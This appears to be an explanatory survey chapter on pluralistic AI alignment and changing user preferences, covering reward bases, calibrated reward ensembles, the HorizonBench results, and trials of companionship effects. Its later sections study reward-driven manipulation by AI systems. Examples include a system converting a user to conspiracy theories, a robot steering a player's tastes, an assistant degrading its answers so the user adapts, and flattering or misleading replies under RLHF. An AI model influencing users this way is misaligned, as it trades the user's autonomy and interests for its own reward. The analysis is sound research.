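A reward basis is a small set of shared reward functions, and each person's own reward function is a weighted sum of them. When a person's preferences change, the system can keep the shared functions and adjust her weights instead of moving her to another group.

Suppose the basis has one function for brevity and one for warmth. A short, cool reply scores 2 for brevity and −1 for warmth, while a long, kind reply scores −1 and 2. For a user with weights of 1 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, the short reply's total is 1.8 and the long reply's is −0.6. If her weights later change to 0.3 and 1, the short reply's total falls to −0.4 and the long reply's rises to 1.7. The system can follow her by learning two new weights rather than a new reward model.

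*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses this idea to keep an AI system up to date with a changing society. First, developers learn the basis and each annotator's weights from a large set of comparisons. For each question the system has to answer, a language model writes several candidate answers, a "jury" of individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Years later, the developers ask new participants a small selection of the original questions, fit weights for them over the old basis, and add the resulting reward models to the jury pool. This takes little new data because, according to earlier work that Freedman cites, developers can estimate a person's weights from as few as ten comparisons.

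Freedman tested the method on simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The basis consisted of six moral concerns from psychology: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand. Three-quarters of the sixteenth-century annotators, for example, gave authority a large positive weight, while 70% of the twenty-first-century ones gave it a negative weight. The fitted reward models ranked pairs of answers the same way as the true ones 86% to 91% of the time.

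Juries of 30 then chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers, so replacing the jurors changed the system's behaviour. Adding new jurors without removing the old ones was less reliable, because the system could keep giving the old answers. On gender equality, a jury drawn equally from all three centuries most often chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite under two voting rules and the twentieth-century jury's favourite under two others.

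Freedman therefore proposes a sliding window that keeps only jurors from the last ω rounds of recruitment. The distance between the jury's preferences and those of the current population is then at most the sum of three errors:

error in fitting jurors' weights + error from having a limited number of jurors + (ω − 1) × δ / 2

where δ is the most that the population can change between rounds. With five rounds and a δ of 0.05, the last term is 0.1. It has almost the same form as the drift in the earlier example with blunt feedback, and it creates the same trade-off, because a longer window supplies more jurors but makes them less current. More jurors reduce the second error only slowly. With a basis of six functions, it takes more than 30 times as many to halve Freedman's estimate of it.

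This method follows a population through new cohorts of participants, not the same individuals over time. The proof holds whether people change their minds or are replaced by others with different views. A new cohort might show that users in general now want warmer replies, but not whether a particular user does. To follow her, developers could ask her for new comparisons every few months and refit her weights using the same fitting step.

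A fixed basis also cannot express a preference on a dimension it lacks. If users begin to care about whether an answer cites its sources, no combination of weights on brevity and warmth can represent that. Answers with sources tend to be longer, so the system might lower these users' weight on brevity and give them longer answers without sources. Freedman's experiment could not reveal this problem, because the same six concerns made up the basis and generated the preferences. The error bound doesn't cover it either, because it compares only the parts of people's preferences that the basis can express. Developers would have to watch for comparisons that the refitted weights still predict badly, and learn a new basis when these became common.

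### Inferring changes from conversation

All of the methods described so far need new comparisons or ratings before they can update. An assistant that talks with the same user for months might update sooner, by inferring what she wants from what she says about her life. HorizonBench, for which Li and colleagues collected their 13-week survey of everyday preferences, tests whether language models can do this.

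The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Some life events change a few of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event to the assistant but doesn't say what they now want, although their new preferences may show in later conversations. One simulated restaurant owner at first likes emotional support in the form of stories. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. Later she asks for a boost of confidence before a radio debate, and the model being tested has to choose among five replies, including a plan and a story.

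Li and colleagues gave 25 models the full history. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores that low are possible because the benchmark includes only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, all got wrong without the history. When models made mistakes on changed preferences, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

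Li and colleagues conclude that models fail to update their beliefs about users. The results support this, but the effect is small compared with the models' other difficulties. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the errors would have occurred even if no preferences had changed. The models' tendency to choose outdated replies was stronger in some conditions. On questions written by OpenAI's o3 model, the outdated share was 38.2%, and it rose to 58.8% when users only hinted at their preferences.

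The models' choices were also only weakly related to how often users had expressed each preference. In about two-thirds of the histories where Li and colleagues could compare the two, users had expressed the new preference more often than the old one. A system that recognised and counted these expressions would therefore favour the current preference in most of those histories.

The length of the history alone doesn't explain the failures. On a sample of 200 questions, Li and colleagues tested two newer models, first with the full history and then with only the relevant conversations. Next, they added one sentence in which the user stated the change outright.

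| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but the added sentence raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points, so the models had trouble working out what an event implied. They still made many mistakes after the user had told them the answer, so inference wasn't their only problem. Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% suggests that newer models may do better than the original 25, although a score on 200 questions isn't directly comparable with one on the full benchmark.

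Many assistants save space by searching past conversations for passages related to the current request, but this made the results worse. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when it was given only the ten passages that best matched the question by keyword. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random selection would have. For example, a passage about a restaurant fire has few words in common with a request for confidence before a debate. Memory software that summarised conversations as they arrived did no better than using the full history. The two newer models did worse when they answered from notes they had written themselves than when they reread the relevant conversations.

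Life events do not always determine what someone will want next, so even careful readers would sometimes predict it wrongly. Three people read each old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions.

An assistant could also update too readily. In the simulator, only 15% of life events change any preferences, a rate Li and colleagues chose to fit their survey, so an assistant that assumed a change after every event would usually be wrong. But 59% of the benchmark's questions concern preferences that have changed, so a model could score well by expecting more change than it would find in ordinary use. Instead of assuming a change when a user mentions a new job or an illness, the assistant could ask whether she still wants the same kind of answer. In these tests, one plain statement from the user helped more than any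 search or memory method.

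## Replacing groups with a set of reward functions

Keeping a person's group assignment current requires new information from that person. Halpern and colleagues argue that preferences are too fluid for fixed groups, and they propose a method that doesn't assign people to groups at all. They learn a small, weighted set of reward functions from the share of annotators who preferred each response, so developers don't need to record who chose what.

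### Matching the split on every pair

Halpern and colleagues call the set an ensemble. Each reward function in it votes for the response it scores higher, and its vote counts in proportion to its weight, with all the weights adding up to one. Unlike a reward basis, an ensemble never adds the functions' scores together.

For a given prompt and two responses, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward functions that vote for it. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

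average over pairs of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

The average covers pairs of responses written by the starting language model. If ε is zero, the votes match the annotators' split on every pair.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a blunt reply and 40% prefer a gentle one. Two opposed reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this split, so the error is zero. A single deterministic function can only predict that all annotators prefer the same reply. If it predicts that 100% prefer the blunt one, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

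Matching the splits does not reveal what individual annotators want. In one population, half of the people might rank replies in the order short, medium, long, and the other half in reverse. Every pair then splits 50/50. In a second population, half might rank them medium, short, long, and the other half long, short, medium. Every pair still splits 50/50, but the medium reply, which was nobody's favourite in the first population, is now the favourite of half the people. An ensemble built from the first population's rankings would be perfectly calibrated to the second, yet none of its functions would put the medium reply first.

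Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any ensemble that matches the shares, rather than trying to recover the true mixture of annotators. To match people's first choices as well, developers would have to ask people to rank several responses or pick the best one.

### What the theorems guarantee

An ensemble containing every annotator's own reward function would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be as large as the population, and developers can't observe those functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with every share known exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find one in time polynomial in the number of responses.

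If annotators rank m responses consistently, a perfect ensemble needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions, or 46 for ten responses. Making the votes on different pairs fit together is harder. Suppose 70% of annotators appear to prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of these majorities, so the three shares can't total more than 200%. Here they total 210%, so no ensemble can reproduce them. This is easy to check with three responses. With many, a fast check would also give a fast way to rank items while contradicting as few pairwise results as possible, a problem known to be NP-hard.

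Approximate ensembles can be much smaller. To keep the error at or below ε, 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough. The proof supposes that k annotators are picked at random, as in an opinion poll, and that each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k. The expected squared error on a pair is then p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since this bound holds on average over the random picks, at least one choice of annotators must do as well or better. With 25 functions, the guaranteed squared error is 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points. With eight, it is about 0.03, or 18 points. These figures don't depend on the size of the population, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find the ensemble.

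A calibrated ensemble could also contain a function that most people would find objectionable. To detect one, Halpern and colleagues use a disagreement score, Φ, which is the chance that the function and a random annotator prefer different responses. A function is an outlier if

Φ > β × Φ_min + (β + 1) × √ε

where Φ_min is the lowest score any function could achieve and β is a threshold of at least 2 that the developers choose. Outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and developers can remove them all and still have an error of at most

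(√ε + 1/(β − 1))²

This limit is 0.0625 for a perfect ensemble and a β of 5. The guarantee is weaker for realistic ensembles. If the initial error is 0.01, the limit rises to about 0.12.

Removing outliers can also remove the reward function that represents a minority. Suppose a tenth of annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair, and a perfect ensemble represents both camps. The majority's function disagrees with 10% of choices, so with a β of 5, any function that disagrees with more than 50% is an outlier. The minority's function disagrees with 90%, so it counts as one. Removing it raises the error by only 0.01, but no function in the ensemble then represents the minority.

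### Fitting each model to the remaining error

Since perfect ensembles are so hard to find, Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one step by step:

1. Fit a reward model to the annotators' shares instead of the majority's choices, so that a 60/40 split becomes a target of 0.6.
2. Calculate the remaining error, p − p̂, for every pair.
3. Fit a new reward model to the remaining errors and add it to the ensemble.
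4. Adjust all the weights to make the squared error on the training data as small as possible.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ensemble reaches a set size or stops improving on held-out comparisons.

In the 60/40 example, the first model votes for the blunt reply, so p̂ is 1 and the remaining error is −0.4. Step 3 fits the new model's Bradley-Terry probability for the blunt reply to this error. A probability can't be negative, so the closest fit is near zero, and the new model scores the gentle reply much higher. Step 4 can then set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

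The order of the responses matters on pairs that the ensemble already gets right. If everyone prefers A and the first model does too, the remaining error is zero. The probability that best matches this error is again near zero, so the new model learns to prefer whichever response comes second. Developers can cancel this effect by including every pair in both orders. The new model's best target is then 0.5 plus the remaining error, which is 0.5 for the unanimous pair and 0.1 for the 60/40 pair.

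Each new reward model requires another round of training, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best ensemble of a given size, so its value depends on how well it works in practice.

### Tests on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight reward models on four datasets, starting each model from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Three of the datasets contain human judgements, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, uses ten existing reward models as annotators.

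They compared each ensemble with the best deterministic model, which predicts the majority's choice on every held-out pair. Ensembles of two to four models already had a lower squared error on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

This benchmark favors the single model by assuming it knows every majority in advance, which no trained model could. But the single model must predict 0% or 100% on every pair, which produces large errors when people disagree. An ensemble made of any reward function and its exact opposite, with equal weights, predicts a 50/50 split on every pair without using any information about people's preferences. If the majority's share on a pair is p, the ensemble's squared error is (p − 0.5)², while the deterministic model's is (1 − p)². The deterministic model's error is larger by 0.75 − p, so the uninformed ensemble has the lower average error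 whenever the average majority share is below 75%.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges per comparison | Average majority share | Deterministic model's error minus error of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% | −0.09 |

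Beating the deterministic model therefore means little on MultiPref, but it means more on the Reddit summaries, where an ensemble has to learn something about which summaries people prefer. The average majority share reported for MultiPref, 63%, is also consistent with a lot of noise. Four judges tossing fair coins would average 69%, although the treatment of ties may have lowered the reported figure.

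A single Bradley-Terry model trained on the same shares would be a stronger baseline, because it outputs probabilities and can reproduce a 60/40 split exactly. Halpern and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Score gaps in a Bradley-Terry model have to add up, a limitation that ensembles avoid. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the shorter of two replies and 40% always prefer the longer. Given a short, a medium, and a long reply, every pair splits 60/40 in favor of the shorter one. A Bradley-Terry model that matches the short-medium and medium-long splits has to predict that 69% of people prefer short over long. But the Bradley-Terry model that fits all three pairs best has an average squared error of only about 0.001, compared with 0.16 for the deterministic model.

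In follow-up work, Fang and colleagues trained single Bradley-Terry models on the share of annotators who preferred each response, using several datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested them on a separate benchmark for reward models. With eight-billion-parameter models, using shares instead of majority labels reduced the squared error from 0.275 to 0.234 for MultiPref but increased it from 0.235 to 0.248 for HelpSteer2. They cite Halpern and colleagues' work but don't test its ensemble, so we can't tell from these results whether several deterministic models predict how people split better than one model that outputs probabilities.

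### Whether the reward functions represent different tastes

Besides improving predictions, an ensemble provides several scores to train on, so it could produce several language models with different styles or views. By contrast, training a language model to maximize a single Bradley-Terry model's score favours one kind of response, however accurate that model's probabilities are.

To see how much the reward models differ, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and had every model rank them. The rankings differed considerably, though less among the models for Reddit summaries. But a model that scored responses at random would differ from the others even more, so different rankings are not evidence that each model captures a taste that some people hold.

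The responses the models ranked highest seem to differ more in style than in opinion. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five models' top responses were cautious but varied in length and emphasis. For a question about the most difficult sport, two of the five models ranked the same response highest. Halpern and colleagues say they picked these prompts by hand to illustrate their point.

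Annotators may disagree largely about style. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as response style or an underspecified task. When a task is underspecified, annotators may split because they read the request differently. A clarifying question could then be more useful than a set of reward functions that each assume a different reading.

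### What developers gain and lose without group labels

The method answers part of the fluidity objection because it has no group assignments to go out of date. If equal numbers of people switch preferences in each direction, the ensemble remains calibrated. If the split moves from 60/40 to 40/60, developers can learn this from a new sample of people and swap the two weights, without tracing the original annotators. They can also use datasets that don't identify annotators, provided several people judged each pair. An and Du note that datasets often lack this information.

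Calibration doesn't require people's preferences to carry over between situations either. Suppose half of the annotators want blunt comments on code and gentle ones on essays, while the other half want the reverse. Annotators then split 50/50 on both kinds of prompt. An ensemble with one function that always prefers bluntness and one that always prefers gentleness matches both splits, even though neither function describes any of the annotators. This is harmless if developers only want to reproduce the population's splits. But a user who chooses the blunt function because she likes its comments on code will get blunt comments on her essays, where she wants gentle ones.

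Halpern and colleagues fit the shares as if everyone had answered on the same date, so their model does not account for change over time. When comparisons are collected over a long period, this assumption can fail in ways that no choice of weights can correct. In an extreme case, everyone prefers A to B in January, B to C in June, and C to A in December. The best ensemble gives each of these preferences two-thirds of the vote, which leaves a squared error of 0.11 on every pair, even though people were unanimous each time.

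Noise is probably a more common problem, because a calibrated ensemble reproduces mistakes along with real disagreement. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time, a fifth of the ensemble's weight will go to functions that score B higher. An ordinary reward model fitted to the same choices would still rank A first.

Without group labels, developers also can't audit results group by group. The average error could be low even if no function consistently represents a minority's preferences, and developers couldn't find that minority's members in the data to check.

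### Three ways to use an ensemble

A calibrated ensemble doesn't determine which response a particular user should receive. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use it, which differ in what the system must know about the user.

| Mode | What the user receives | If her preferences change |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Responses from all the language models, or one response that combines them | She can choose a different response from the list |
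| Steerable | A response from the model that best matches her stated preference | The system needs a new statement from her |
| Distributional | A response from one model, drawn at random according to the weights | Her chance of getting what she wants changes, but the system does nothing differently |

The balanced mode requires no information about the user. Halpern and colleagues recommend it for open-ended advice and brainstorming, where seeing several views is useful. It suits requests for quick feedback less well, since the user would have to read several replies to find the one she wanted.

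Random selection keeps responses varied across the population, but it can serve individuals worse than a single model does. In the 60/40 example, users who prefer blunt replies get one 60% of the time, and users who prefer gentle replies get one 40% of the time, so 52% of replies suit the person who receives them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Giving everyone blunt replies would suit 60%, but the minority would never get a gentle one. Halpern and colleagues recommend random selection mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself.

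Only the steerable mode tries to give each user what she personally wants, and it brings back the problem the ensemble was meant to avoid. If the system stores which model a user chose, that record can go out of date just as a group assignment can. Halpern and colleagues propose choosing a model afresh for each prompt, so that a user could get blunt comments on code and gentle ones on essays. But the system would then need her preference for each prompt, and someone would have to describe the models well enough for her to choose between them. Halpern and colleagues did not test any of the three modes with users.

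They also advise against applying pairwise calibration to some highly contested or sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting the population's split. They keep the ensemble small partly to limit personalization, which they worry could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. An and Du list the underlying difficulty of protecting minority values without unstable over-personalization as an open problem.

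Another approach is to build a separate reward function with each user. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair (2025) used a language model to guide people through critiques of an AI agent's behaviour, helping them work out their preferences. A second language model then used each person's dialogue to judge new behaviour on her behalf. In studies with 30 participants, this method was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflection. It suits people who form their preferences while answering. But the dialogue records what a user thought on one occasion, so she would have to repeat or at least correct it when her preferences changed.

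## Systems that influence preferences, and which preferences should count

A user's older preference should sometimes count for more than her newer one, but methods for tracking preferences assume that the system should follow her when she changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Deciding which preference should count is even harder if the assistant spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health because this kept her satisfied. Alice may then be sincerely happy with a preference that would have horrified her at the start.

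### Reward functions that a system can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, by adding a variable θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges the system, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The rule for what happens next becomes

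T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ also has its own reward function, R_θ(state, action, next state), which means that two versions of the same person can score the same step differently.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

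| Who judges the step | Reward for showing conspiracy theories | Reward for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 on the first, while he still objects, and 100 on each of the next two, for a total of 100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time will therefore convert him. Over two steps it would not, because converting him would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20. If the system scored all three steps by Bob's original preferences, converting him would earn −300.

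Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies each to Bob over three steps, starting from his original state.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Influence it can encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert him | Moving people into states that yield more reward |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Any change that people approve of afterwards |
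| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Holding people to their starting preferences, or pushing them away from those preferences in order to satisfy them |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Do nothing | Whatever those versions of her would reward |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how she changes | Do nothing | None, and often no useful action either |
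| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Do nothing | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | Whatever that version would reward |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Do nothing | Only changes that all versions accept |

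Under simplifying assumptions, some of these objectives resemble existing practice. Recommendation systems that maximize clicks over time come close to real-time reward. RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Fitting a reward model once and then using it to train a system for long conversations resembles initial reward.

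Initial reward looks safe in Bob's case only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If developers fitted the reward model after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would revive his interest if he ever lost it. Refitting the model wouldn't necessarily help, since he would keep asking for more of them. Freezing a person's group assignment has a similar risk.

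Acting on an initial preference can also lead a person to reject it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preference will encourage him to write, and will keep encouraging him after he becomes miserable.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans only partly protects users. It rules out slow persuasion, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. For example, clickbait earns more reward at first but later makes users distrust the recommendations, so only a system that plans beyond the next click has an incentive to avoid it.

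### When influence is legitimate

Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, a good teacher and a propagandist both influence people, so another test is needed to distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence.

The reward functions alone can't provide that test. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the reward functions must treat the two cases the same way. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob.

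The difference has to come from facts outside the numbers, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether she had asked for this kind of help. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people express preferences about influence itself. Diana could then tell the trainer in advance that she wants it to overrule her when she is tired. This would not settle every case, because Alice gave her assistant such an instruction and later withdrew it.

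### How reassigning people could pay

In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a system can gain more reward by changing someone's tastes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player who enjoys putting onions in pots, delivering finished plates, or a mix of both, and who comes to enjoy whichever task she does more. Each dish takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can earn two more points per dish than one who loves plates. A robot that maximizes her reward, judged by her preferences at each moment, can increase it by blocking the plates until she starts handling onions.

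They don't discuss preference groups, but we can reasonably infer that a system that keeps reassigning people could face the same incentive. Suppose members of Group 1 want thorough answers with checked sources, which are hard for the system to produce, so its best replies score 6. Members of Group 2 want short, friendly replies, and the system's best ones score 9. A user in Group 1 gives a short, friendly reply a 3. Assume that after two months of only such replies, she gets used to them and the system moves her to Group 2.

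| Policy over 12 months | Score if her group assignment follows her | Score if she stays in Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give her thorough answers | 12 × 6 = 72 | 72 |
| Give her short replies | 2 × 3 + 10 × 9 = 96 | 12 × 3 = 36 |

Updating her assignment lets the system earn more reward by changing her preferences, provided that it plans more than four months ahead. The system's usual checks would not reveal the problem, because she would now choose the replies that Group 2's reward model predicts, and asking her again later would show only that the change had lasted. To find out whether the system caused the change, developers would need to compare her with similar users randomly assigned to keep receiving thorough answers.

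Group 2's higher score may not mean that its members are more satisfied. The two groups' scores have no common scale, so training could simply have placed all of Group 2's scores three points higher. The system would then have the same incentive to move people into Group 2, even though doing so would make nobody better off.

This incentive applies to systems that optimize reward over months of interaction. A system trained on one reply at a time doesn't plan how to change what users want, although its replies might still do so.

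### Trials of what people want after using AI

Several recent experiments test whether using an AI system changes what people want from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version was warm, joked, and expressed emotions and an interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

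At the end of the month, people who had talked with relationship-seeking versions rated their intention to seek AI companionship about six points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked with relationship-avoiding versions. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

Enjoyment, however, declined. The relationship-seeking versions started 11 points ahead on how engaging users found them, but led by only four in the twentieth session. Users never found them more helpful, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term judgements typically used to train AI overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Annotators who compare single replies would therefore rate a warm assistant more highly than regular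 users eventually would.

They also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Random changes in ratings would put some of them in this category anyway, so the comparison between versions is more informative. It implies that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show this pattern.

A 28-day trial in collaboration with OpenAI found a related shift. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk with ChatGPT every day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants reported whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. They could choose both.

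| Topic of conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Since wishes hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics, a general rise in enthusiasm for AI that month can't explain the result. But only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the analysis, and those who complete a month of daily conversations may be unusually open to AI. Shi and colleagues also relied on what people said they would choose rather than on whom they actually turned to. Both trials took these measurements at the end of the month, so they don't show whether the change would last once the daily conversations stopped.

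Removing personalization might not prevent such effects. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model with two personalized ones, one drawing on earlier conversations and the other on a survey, in a five-day trial with 992 people. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalization did, although the personalized models affected how people sought advice and shared information.

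There is also some evidence that preferences are stable over a much longer period. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 of the PRISM participants two years after they first scored AI responses. The participants preferred a model trained on the 2023 scores to a generic one, so at least some of the tastes in the old data remained useful. Most of these tastes were probably shared, because adapting the model to each person's scores added little beyond training it on everyone's scores together.

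These trials show that a few weeks of use can change whether people want companionship or personal support from an AI, but they don't show that it changes what people want in an ordinary answer, which is what most preference groups would describe.

### Whose judgement should count

Keswani and colleagues asked which of a person's sessions a model should match, and the same question arises when her preferences conflict across months or years. Suppose the assistant did nothing to change Alice's mind about fast food. The obvious reason to order the meal is that she will eat it and live with the consequences. An assistant that holds people to old instructions denies them the freedom to change their minds. Yet people sometimes give an instruction because they expect to want something else later. A system that always obeys the latest request does not help a student who wants on Sunday to write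 her own essay but no longer wants to by Thursday. Relying on current preferences also gives no protection against a system that helped produce them.

Many philosophers therefore give more weight to considered preferences, roughly what a person would want if she were informed, calm and thinking clearly. This explains why a preference based on a false belief seems to count for less. If Alice wants fast food because she wrongly believes her illness has gone, satisfying that preference doesn't help her. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a collective version, in which AI would serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

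Nobody can observe such preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues point out that the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer would have to be omniscient, and they doubt that any learning method could recover a person's one true reward function, if one exists. A system designed to follow what Alice would supposedly want on reflection could overrule almost anything she said on that basis. A more modest approach is to give her the relevant facts and ask again. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, students' preferences about education changed when the students learned that some of the beliefs behind those preferences were wrong.

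Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and says she should choose according to a weighted average of their utilities. This is appealing because the preferences she has at one time don't override all the others. A young person should care about the interests of her older self even if she doesn't yet share them, and the sacrifices she made in the past may still deserve some weight.

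It is hard to set the weights and to decide which selves get one. If both possible versions of Bob count equally over the three steps, doing nothing scores 30 − 300 = −270 and converting him scores −300 + 300 = 0, so equal weighting favours conversion. The original Bob would need about 65% of the weight to prevent it. But the conspiracy theorist never exists if the system does nothing. If his preferences count anyway, then preferences that the system could create help to justify creating them. The calculation also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which is no easier to establish than a common scale for two preference groups.

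In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the target of alignment should be normative standards suited to an AI system's social role, rather than preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good tutor, for example, doesn't write a student's essay just because she asks. That standard would stay the same even if the tutor persuaded her to want finished essays, so a system held to it would gain nothing by changing her preferences.

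However, standards of this kind leave many choices open. The role of a tutor rules out writing a student's essay, but her preferences still have to determine whether she gets blunt or gentle comments. The standards can also change, and people who disagree about what an assistant is for will disagree about them too.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

People with few options may stop wanting what they can't get. These adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who treats satisfaction as a sign of success. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who reject taking preferences at face value under inequality, because power relations shape what people want from work, care and much else.

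An assistant could shape a user's preferences by doing a task badly. Suppose it explains medical questions poorly in a user's first language. After a few failures, she asks it only for short translations, which it does well, and her ratings rise. The system then groups her with users who like brief answers. According to its records, she is satisfied and it predicts her preferences accurately, although she would still value a good explanation if she could get one.

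The case for discounting these preferences is that satisfying them rewards whoever limited the options. But adapting can be sensible. A runner with a damaged knee may come to love swimming, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really want to swim. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's endorsement distinguishes them from the rest. Endorsement is an imperfect test, since someone who has adapted thoroughly may endorse the result.

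Developers can sometimes check more directly by restoring the missing option. If the assistant's medical explanations improve, it can offer the user one and see whether she wants more. A system that relied on her group assignment would never make the offer.

### Serving a group over time

A system shared by several people may be able to satisfy them in turn. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, call this temporal pluralism. To evaluate it, a designer has to specify a measure of how well each person has fared so far, when to apply it, and how to combine the results.

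Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food. It then multiplies the counts from all the checks together. Multiplying favours equal treatment because one very low count greatly lowers the product.

With only two friends and 20 dinners, alternating gives counts of 5 and 5 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, for a score of 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If one friend gets eight of the first ten dinners and the other catches up later, the score is 8 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 1,600. If one friend gets all of the first ten, the score is zero, even though the final totals are equal. With a check only at the end, all three schedules would score the same.

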